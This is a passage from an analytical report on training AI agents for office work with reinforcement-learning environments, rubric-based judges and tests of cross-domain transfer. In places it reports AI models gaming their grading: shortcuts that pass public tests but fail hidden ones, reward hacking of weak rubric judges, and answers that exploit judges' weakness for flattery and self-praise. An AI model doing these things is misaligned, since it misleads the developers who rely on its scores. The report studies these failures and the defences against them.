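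The comparison covers only the inputs that someone thought to test, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes substantial work. If the software is public, a model may also already know the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on long projects, uses official test suites that anyone can download, so an agent could store the expected outputs instead of writing a working program. Its graders also run altered versions of the tests, with different numbers and different correct answers. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), another coding evaluation, a model wrote special shortcuts for well-known public functions that failed the hidden checks. Reviewers found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%.

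The larger problem for office work is that replication training doesn't give the model practice at making office decisions. A model rebuilding an accounting package would have to work out how the software compares an invoice with a delivery record, but it would never have to decide whether to pay for forty chairs when thirty-eight arrived. Barnett and colleagues call their tasks "somewhat artificial" even as programming, and they doubt that replication training alone would lead to the full automation of labour.

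### Generated applications

AI systems can also write the applications, the tasks and the graders. In *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, Redwood Research doubted that AI systems could build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. They come close to doing so in *Echoverse*, although people still write the initial scenarios and supervise the process.

AI agents expand these scenarios into a specification, and then a list of claims about what the application must do. In an email program, for example, a sent message should appear in the recipient's inbox. Other agents write the program and its database. Testing agents use the program as a person would, compare the results with the database and send faults back for repair. An application moves to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains. The agents then write tasks about records in the database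 and query it for the correct answers. Another agent, which has access to the program's code as well as its screens, checks that each task is possible.

These checks still miss faults, and small faults add up over a long task. If each of twenty steps works 99% of the time, all twenty work only 82% of the time. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) warns that such errors in generated websites lead to wrong scores and can destabilise training. Pandya and colleagues found some faults in their environments only when models began to fail. On a copy of a lodging site, the models could not operate the control for the number of guests, though a person might have used it without trouble. Fixing the control raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In a messaging program, the grader no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded until the agents fixed it.

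A model trained on the lodging site scored 38.5% after two rounds of repairs to the site, up from 16.2%. The tasks also changed, so the two scores come from different tests. RL in five repaired applications gave a cleaner result, raising the score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

Pandya and colleagues argue that developers should put more effort into improving each environment than into building more of them. They trained one model on simple copies of two websites and another on more detailed copies, in which early choices affected later steps, then tested both on the live sites. On a recipe site, the untrained model scored 80%. Training on the simple copy lowered the score to 75%, while training on the detailed copy raised it to 85%. On a site for AI developers, the simple copy made no difference and the detailed one raised the score from 48% to 65%. Each test had only a few dozen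 tasks, so the five-point drop amounts to about two tasks.

Other projects have built far more environments but put less into each one. *Weblica* (2026) generated 2,560 training websites, but they have no server database and only store values such as shopping cart contents in the browser. *MintAct* (2026) made about 16,300 tasks across 3,348 environments and used a judging model to score them. *CUA-Gym* falls in between, with 32,112 tasks in 110 environments and programs that grade them. Its last round of filtering, by a panel of language models and then by trial runs with a strong model, removed about 12% of the tasks that had passed the tests at the starting and finished states. Wang and colleagues note that their copied websites still leave out login procedures, connections to other companies' software and rare server failures.

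The data inside a generated application is also often invented. Pandya and colleagues filled their lodging site with real public listings and their discussion forum with 2.55 million real comments. They had no comparable public data for email, calendars, banking and health records, so they used software to generate that data. A generated mailbox can be consistent and full of messages, but it will contain a firm's odd rules and old disputes only if someone has described them to the software. Archives that developers buy from real companies may already contain them.

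## Which knowledge-work tasks can be turned into training environments?

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that a model can learn to do a task extremely well if it can practise in an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025). This means that the model can start again and make many attempts, and that an automated process can score each one. Invoice matching is well suited to this kind of practice, because a developer can reset the accounting system, run many copies of it at once and have a program check the result.

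### Tasks that resist practice

Phoning the supplier about the two missing chairs fails the first condition, because the supplier will remember the first call and respond differently to the second. Pay negotiations and court hearings have the same problem. A developer can have another model play the supplier, but the model in training then learns what works on the stand-in, which may give in more easily than a real supplier would.

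Decisions with slow results are hard to turn into training environments. A company that changes its credit policy may wait a year to find out whether fewer customers default, and it can't try many policies on the same customers. Old data solves this problem for some tasks. For example, a developer can score a sales forecast against past sales, provided the model did not see those figures in pretraining. Old data is less useful for the credit policy because the records show only how customers behaved under the policy the company had.

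Much ordinary writing meets the first two conditions but not the third. A model can draft the letter to the supplier a thousand times at little cost, and a program can check that it mentions thirty-eight chairs, but not whether it is tactful. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), an automatic check such as a software test costs a fraction of a cent and takes milliseconds, while people or large models have to judge work without a definite answer, which is slower and more expensive.

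A task can also look impossible to check simply because models are still bad at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade.

### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to rate every task in the US economy for how well it suits RL. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17,951 O*NET tasks from 894 occupations and asked how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an AI system could learn each one. The model first decided whether the task requires substantial physical work, and 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores failed this gate and received zero. It rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for RL:

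| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A developer can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Cases resemble each other and need little breadth of expertise | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
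| Feedback | Signals about performance are quick and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without operating a screen | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The work leaves something that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The index rescales the average of the eight scores, *S*, to run from 0 to 100:

index = (*S* − 1) / 9 × 100

Suppose invoice matching averages 7.3, with a high score for verification and a lower one for variability because suppliers' invoices differ. Its index is (7.3 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 70. The average for all tasks that pass the physical gate is 52.

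The model rated each task in the context of its occupation. Its instructions described subjective work as trainable if someone can break it into checkable criteria. They also allowed for methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, so the index is partly a forecast.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance. Data entry keyers score highest at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Tax preparers score 71. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs average 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and business and financial jobs 50, compared with 8 for construction. Scores are highest for jobs in the middle of the career ladder and lowest for executives.

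Because the index is an average of eight dimensions, a task can score highly even if nobody can tell good attempts from bad ones. A task that scored 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would have an index of 87.5, higher than any occupation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. But this is a better argument for using the lowest score than the average, since either fault alone could prevent training. Such cases are probably rare, because most of the scores rise and fall together. Tool access is the exception, and a high score for it can raise the index of a task that scores low on most other dimensions.

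The best-known earlier measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, scores tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Across all occupations, the two measures have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and to −0.10 for a version of the earlier measure based on human ratings. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both measures giving physical work low scores.

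Within knowledge work, the measures differ most for jobs such as editor, writer and physicist, where a model can save a lot of time but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. By contrast, power plant operators and air traffic controllers score above the median on the new index and below it on the old one. They handle little text, but their instruments give immediate feedback. Mental health counsellors show the same pattern, which is surprising because the description of the verification dimension uses psychotherapy as its example of contested judgment. However, they score only 5 to 7 points above the new index's median of 29, which physical jobs pull down.

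### Consistent ratings can still be wrong

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, rated the same tasks, and the three sets of occupation scores correlate at about 0.97. The ranking therefore depends little on which model does the rating. It could still be wrong, because the models learned from similar text and followed the same instructions, so they may share mistaken ideas about which work is easy to simulate. Some of the agreement also comes from the easier question of which tasks are physical, where any two models gave the same answer about 94% of the time. The models agreed less on how high the scores should be. GLM-5.3 gave non-physical tasks an average of 60, while the other two gave them an average of 52.

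*VADE* (2026), which describes a system for making checkable tasks from professional sources, includes a banking question whose hidden scoring rejected a valid answer. That answer was based on the amount for California, and a primary source explicitly supported it. The question had passed a test in which a second solver independently reproduced the expected answer, but that solver worked only with the evidence selected for the question and so could not discover that another answer was also valid.

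To test the index directly, researchers could build environments for high- and low-scoring tasks, spend about the same on each, and compare how much a model improved. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report no such test and leave comparison with actual automation to later work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that the older exposure scores explain only part of how people use generative AI in their jobs, which suggests some caution about the index. How much people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how well a model could learn it through practice.

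### Rubrics for open-ended work

The index assumes that models can be trained on subjective work by having a judging model score each attempt against a rubric. For the supplier letter, a rubric might require that the letter state both quantities, ask for a corrected invoice and avoid accusing anyone of fraud.

In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested this kind of training on professional documents for Surge AI, which sells such data. Experts in ten fields, including law, insurance and construction, wrote questions based on their recent work. Each question came with a real document, typically 27 pages long, and a rubric with about 11 criteria. Some criteria gave credit for what a user would expect, and others deducted points for likely mistakes. The researchers first trained the open model Kimi-K2.7 on 600 tasks, using written feedback on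 earlier attempts. They then trained it with RL on another 865 tasks, with eight attempts at each, and used a smaller model to judge every criterion.

On 100 tasks kept out of training, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 13.0% after the feedback stage and to 24.5% after the first round of RL. It rose in all ten fields. The answers did not get longer on average, so the model was not meeting more criteria just by writing more. The best model on the public leaderboard at the time scored 30.7%.

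The formula for the reward affects what the model learns. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained separate versions of an Nvidia model on five sets of tasks, four of them graded by a judging model. Two of the sets used this reward:

*r* = (*c* + 0.5*a*) / 1.5

Here *c* is the share of criteria met, and *a* is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, meeting nine gives 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, while meeting all ten gives 1. Meeting the last remaining criterion therefore adds 0.4, while meeting each earlier one adds less than 0.07, so the model gains much more by completing a nearly perfect answer than by slightly improving a poor one.

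A model could do well on this kind of score by learning what its judge scores highly. The best evidence against that explanation comes from a version trained to handle requests inside simulated companies, with email, chat, calendars and files. Mehta and Chen tested it on AutomationBench, which another group built and which checks results with programs instead of a judge. Its pass rate rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. The original model opened neither the inbox nor Slack on 74% of the tasks, and training cut that to 41%. Gains ranged from 5 to 23 points across six business departments. Rating the departments' tasks with the RL Feasibility Index would show whether the index predicts these differences.

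Judging models can also assess layout and design. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes training on office files in which software converts slides and documents into images for the judge. For spreadsheets, the judge gets images along with the formulas and recalculated values, so it can check the appearance and the arithmetic. *Writer-R1* (2026) used rubrics to train a small model on writing in six areas, including advertising, education and law. The results depended on how the rubrics were made. RL improved the results in every area with one method, but with another it improved the overall result while lowering the score for academic and engineering writing from 0.78 to 0.74.

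The cost of judging is no longer much of an obstacle for short pieces of text. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a judging model for 50 rounds of training. Each round had 32 prompts with eight attempts at each, so judging each of the 12,800 attempts cost about a tenth of a cent. A judge that has to open and inspect a set of files costs more, and *Agent-R²* describes using one during training as too inefficient.

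A rubric can only reward what its author knows to ask for. If a consultant recommends closing a warehouse, the rubric can check that the report considers the lease and the effect on delivery times, but not whether closing the warehouse turns out to be a good idea. Training then moves the model towards what the rubric's author would have written, including the author's mistakes. A chess model can instead be trained on whether it wins, so it can learn that a move experts recommend is bad.

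### When the judge is too easy to please

Reward hacking is harder to prevent when a language model does the scoring. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Early in the medical run with that judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria the small model had newly earned credit for, and by the end 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

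Many of the errors were simple. If a criterion required a letter to state the shortage and request a new invoice, a judge might accept a letter that only stated the shortage. Judges also gave credit for things the answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in about the same proportions.

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubrics preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, and found the trained model's answers more complete but much less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6%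 went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence shows only a correlation, though, and the panel of judges also consisted of AI models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

The longer a model trains against a fixed rubric, the more its score can overstate the quality of its answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answers to health questions unlike those it had trained on. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. A developer who saw only the training judge's score would have kept training a model that was getting worse. The stronger judge cost 20 times as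 much, so Yang and colleagues used it only for occasional checks.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion does not always raise the score. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 3 points on the health questions and 7 on the scientific ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and in the largest scientific run the score fell 16 points from its peak instead of 22. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach that repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

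Judges have general weaknesses too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers, susceptibility to flattery and a tendency to believe an answer's claims about its own quality. Mehta and Chen therefore told the judge for one of their data sets not to treat an answer's own claims as evidence that it met a criterion.

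Penalties for doing the wrong thing may also help. In Mehta and Chen's simulated companies, the model scored zero or below if it changed anything that should have stayed the same. After this training, it broke a rule on 32.5% of AutomationBench tasks, down from 37.3%. A version trained instead to answer questions about documents broke rules more often than before its training. The two sets of training tasks differed in many other ways, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

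Rubrics seem to work best when the criteria concern facts an expert can specify in advance, such as the correct figure from page 40 of a lease. There is weaker evidence that they work for advice, where much of the quality depends on what is left out.

### What developers work on

Developers have concentrated on a much narrower range of work than they could in principle train agents to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026) covers 43 benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. The researchers used GPT-5 to match each of 10,288 sampled tasks to fields of work and skills in O*NET. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time in a check of 90 examples.

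The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields do most of their work digitally but appear only rarely:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They focus on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

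Differences in feasibility don't seem large enough to explain this. Computing jobs score only 3 points higher than office and administrative jobs on the RL Feasibility Index. A more likely reason is that benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to state and check. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing benchmark tasks, recommends rejecting any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. That is sensible advice for a single benchmark, but if everyone follows it, benchmarks will rarely include work that depends on judgment.

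Even the fields that appear may be covered less fully than their labels suggest. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) grouped 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 kinds of activity and compared them with what benchmarks usually test. Benchmarks often reduce coordination to scheduling and investigation to finding a document, but an investigator also has to decide which evidence matters and work out what happened.

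Benchmarks are only a rough guide to what AI companies train on, because the companies do not publish most of their training environments. The collection that Surge AI used for its document experiment is much more balanced across fields than the public tests. Of the 2,485 tasks that Surge AI catalogued by field, 223 (9%) were legal. But all of the legal tasks involve answering questions about a document, which is only one part of a lawyer's job.

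Karpathy has since put more weight on what the labs choose to train on. In remarks quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he says that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", because models do well on the kinds of task that were part of their RL and struggle with others. Dubach attributes the sharp improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, to what the developer chose to put into training. On this view, a start-up in a neglected field can build its own environment and train a model there without waiting for the large labs. The concentration on programming would also matter less if programming skill is useful in other fields, and *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* points out that software can perform tasks in many of them.

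## Do skills trained in one domain carry over to others?

The more strongly skills transfer from the domains a model has practised to the rest, the fewer domains developers have to supply. Suppose that knowledge work consisted of 100 domains of equal size and a developer built training environments for 20 of them. If training raised success by 40 points in those 20 and by 30 points everywhere else, the average gain would be 32 points, and building environments for the other 80 would add only 8 more. If just 3 points carried over, the average gain would be about 10 points, and building the other 80 would add about 30 more.

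### The comparison with GPT-3

Barnett and colleagues, who proposed replication training, expect skills to transfer well once RL training is varied enough. They compare RL today with language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, the best results came from pretraining a model on general text and then training it again for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, often better than models trained specifically for those tasks. They argue that RL is still at the earlier stage because developers train models in a few narrow environments, and the resulting skills fail outside them. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

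They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. The model's RL stage used roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A thousand times as much computation would match a leading pretraining budget. It would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts and repeats per problem stayed the same. Barnett and colleagues put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, which they compare with the total human effort behind the video game GTA V.

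There are several reasons to doubt the comparison with GPT-3. OpenAI could train GPT-3 on text that people had already written about almost everything, but someone has to build each environment and its grader. Thousands of environments made by the same few methods may also be much less varied than one would expect from their number. GPT-3 may have been able to do so many tasks partly because its training data contained examples of them, since the internet is full of translations, summaries and answered questions. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training would make a model competent at management or at planning outside software.

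Many researchers have nevertheless moved in this direction. *SPADE* (2026) reports a growing consensus that the next frontier for training agents is scaling environments rather than algorithms. But *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that "environment scaling" refers to three different practices: collecting more attempts in a fixed environment, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building environments with new rules. Only the last tests the comparison with GPT-3. The paper also warns that agents' performance often collapses when the rules change.

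### Six kinds of reasoning problem

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran an early test across several domains. They trained separate copies of two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which here means working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it. They tested every copy on 13 sets of problems from across the domains.

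Training in other domains readily raised scores in maths, code and science, but scores on logic, simulation and table problems improved little unless the model practised on problems of that kind. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any practice helped it use what it had already learned. They did not measure the pretraining data, however, and the difficulty of the tests may explain part of the pattern. Even within maths and code, practice in other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones, and it made almost no difference on the hardest.

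Training on all six sets together worked about as well as training on the relevant set alone, and sometimes better. For each domain, the combined run included the same 3,000 problems plus 15,000 from the other five, so the extra problems did little harm.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model on their full collection of 92,000 problems and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same 7-billion-weight base, mostly on maths and science:

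| Test | Trained on six domains | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 44.9 | 38.1 |
| FinQA (tables) | 34.7 | 37.6 |

Maths practice evidently did almost nothing for zebra puzzles, which involve combining clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house. On table questions, which are closer to office work, the results depended on where the training problems came from. The broadly trained model was ahead on HiTab and MultiHiertt, which supplied some of its training problems, but slightly behind on FinQA, which supplied none and asks about figures in financial reports. The FinQA result may be partly because the test rewards arithmetic, which the other models had practised, but it also suggests that "tables" is too broad a category to treat as one domain.

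*Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during RL on maths and found slight negative transfer. After 100 training steps, the model's accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on maths and fallen by 0.31 points on other subjects, and the gap grew as training went on.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Office work usually takes a long series of actions rather than a single answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five simple environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

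Skills carried over well within one environment but mostly did not carry over to others. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success rate on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The same model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, about a twelfth as much. A smaller model gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.3 points in the other environments.

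The averages hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training with the search engine raised success in the shop by 18.5 percentage points, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training in the grid world cut success in the shop from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on the list.

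In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found small losses instead of small gains. They used four environments, including the shop and the household. In the set of runs that covered all four, training in any one of them lowered success in each of the other three, by an average of about 4 points. The two teams started from different models and trained them differently, which may explain why one found gains and the other found losses. In both cases, the effect on other environments was small compared with the gain in the environment where the model practised.

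Liu and colleagues also have evidence on whether earlier exposure to a domain matters, as Cheng and colleagues suspected. They trained a second starting model to imitate recorded attempts in three of the environments, including the shop but not Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After both models practised Sokoban, the unprepared model lost 56% of its success rate in the shop, while the prepared one lost 11%. When they practised in the shop instead, the prepared model lost 36% of its success rate on Sokoban and the unprepared one lost nothing. Exposure to a domain therefore seems to protect skills in it from later training, but to make skills in the domains left out easier to lose. This supports Cheng and colleagues only indirectly, because it concerns keeping a skill rather than gaining one.

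An environment's realism did not determine how useful it was elsewhere. Sokoban preserved other skills better than the household did, although the household looks more like real life. Liu and colleagues noticed that the better environments gave the model more information to read at each step and required longer plans. To test the effect of extra information, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall was blue, to half of the training attempts. Success in unfamiliar environments rose in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 43% in relative terms. For example, after practice in the shop, the prepared model succeeded in the household 25.8% of the time, up from 17.0% without the added text. If the same is true of office software, a developer might get more transfer by filling an inbox with irrelevant messages than by copying the exact look of an email program. However, that advice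 rests on only four toy environments, and Pandya and colleagues found that more detailed copies of websites worked better, although they tested on the same sites.

Weak transfer is less of a problem if a developer can keep adding domains without losing the earlier ones. Xi and colleagues found that this mostly works. After a model trained on the shopping environment was trained on the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training on all five environments in sequence gave results comparable to training on them together.

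### From office work to software

The toy environments contain few of the things that office jobs have in common, such as files, calendars and half-finished records. Experiments on realistic work have found more transfer. Mehta and colleagues trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks in Surge AI's simulated customer-support company, described earlier, and then tested it elsewhere. Its score on simulated retail customer service rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The retail test resembles the training tasks, but Toolathlon includes work as different as grading coursework and managing servers. The share of Toolathlon tasks that the model completed in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

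A later experiment from the same company went further by leaving out a whole domain. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, research and scheduling. None of the tasks was software engineering. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report further tests of the same trained model:

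| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The 5.8-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro is about a third of the gain on the office tasks, a much larger share than Xi and colleagues found. Some of the other gains are easier to explain, because the training tasks borrowed tools from Toolathlon and included some command-line work. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro is a net figure. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, but the overall scores imply that it failed about 35 that the original had solved.

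It is unclear how much of this came from practice. Before RL, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and could have picked up useful habits from those. Ritchie and colleagues ran the training only once and did not compare it with an equal amount of software practice. Software is also the domain that pretraining covers best, so by Cheng and colleagues' reasoning it should be one of the easiest to improve by training in other domains. Training on software and testing on insurance claims would be a harder test of transfer and more useful for office work.

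### Habits and knowledge

Office tasks could not have taught the model how a particular program's code works, so Ritchie and colleagues looked for changes in its approach across 731 pairs of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. The model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread the same material less often, and its code changes averaged 112 added lines, down from 416.

Ritchie and colleagues found similar differences in office tasks. One task was to plan a timetable using only second-year courses. The original model noted this rule and correctly rejected a statistics course that broke it. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it put the course back and wrote that every course met the rule. The trained model followed the rule and moved another course instead. Ritchie and colleagues chose such examples from tasks where training had turned a failure into a success,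 so the figures for all 731 pairs are better evidence of how common improvement was.

Training does not always produce good habits. Xi and colleagues found that more than 10% of their trained agents' failures in every environment came from overconfidence, in which the agent settled on an answer without checking it. Their models were much smaller, and their environments may have given less reason to check. Some habits also suit only certain domains. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training made answers longer in maths and science but shorter in code, logic and tables.

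Knowledge seems to carry over much less. A model that learns to check the ledger after posting an invoice may also learn to check that an insurance claim has gone through, but matching invoices will not teach it which losses a policy excludes. It must have learned that in pretraining or find it in a document while it works. Evidence from trivia questions in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. Models answered correctly much more often after RL, but the original models nearly caught up when they had 256 attempts at each question. The paper concludes that RL mainly makes stored facts easier to recall and adds few new ones.

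Professional standards seem to carry over only in part. Any careful worker checks a total, but an auditor must also record the check in a form that another auditor can follow, and a lawyer must know which authorities a court will accept. A general habit of checking is of little use without knowing what to check for. Tests such as Toolathlon and SWE-Bench Pro measure whether the task is done, so they provide little evidence about how well these standards transfer.

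### A model trained in 147 environments

Most researchers still cannot train models in thousands of environments, but some have used more than a hundred. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model that the company General Reasoning trained in 147 environments. Training used 30,509 of the about 2.2 million tasks in these environments, or 1.4%. Copies of the model work together as a small organisation, in which one acts as chief executive and can bring in up to eight others.

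Over 200 steps of RL, the model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with improvements on 12 of them. Three benchmarks account for more than half of the total gain: research reports (34.7% to 54.8%), financial work (24.1% to 41.5%), and long research and engineering problems (8.1% to 18.9%).

A held-out benchmark is one whose tasks and graders play no part in training. A higher score on it is good evidence that the model has not just memorised answers or learned the quirks of one grader. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues argue that it is better evidence than a higher score on tasks held back from the developer's own environment, which share tools and templates with the training tasks. But the benchmark can still cover a domain the model trained on. Many of General Reasoning's environments involve quantitative finance, scientific research or software. The rise on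 the finance benchmark therefore shows that the model can handle new finance tasks, but not that it could do so without finance training. To test that, Zarov and colleagues would have had to retrain the model without any finance environments.

The result also doesn't show how much the number of environments mattered, because the experiments vary training length and the number of agents but include no model trained for equally long in, say, 15 environments. Part of the rise probably comes from learning to work as an organisation, since the average covers teams of different sizes. Two other models that had not trained this way scored lower as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

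*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three small models in 50, 75 and 85 environments and tested how well they called software functions over several turns. Scores rose with each increase in the number of environments. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which the paper attributes to overlap between the later environments and the earlier ones. But the last increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the one before, so a smaller gain would be expected even without overlap.

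The variety of training data can matter more than its quantity. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), one model was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 20,000 synthetic problems covering four kinds of coding exercise. The second did better on maths tests, which neither had been trained on. Variety may not be the only reason, since one set was real and the other synthetic. All four kinds of exercise also involved code, so the benefit may not extend to a subject like employment law, which is much further from code than maths is.

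### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Whether RL can make up for gaps in pretraining depends on whether it teaches a model new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, RL environments will help little in domains where pretraining gave the model nothing to build on.

Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

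pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). If RL then raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but the problem was already within its reach. A new ability should produce a higher score even when the models before and after RL both get a great many attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the best-known sceptical result, published by Yue and colleagues in 2025. Models trained with RL beat their original versions when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the originals often caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly concentrates a model on methods it already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7%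 to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would amount to a single problem, so it is weak evidence that training put any problem out of the model's reach. The result also gives no sign of new abilities.

Results from agents mostly show the opposite. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an agent trained to use tools increased its lead over its original version as the number of attempts grew. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and answer questions, and the trained model scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents had a lasting advantage across several training methods and models.

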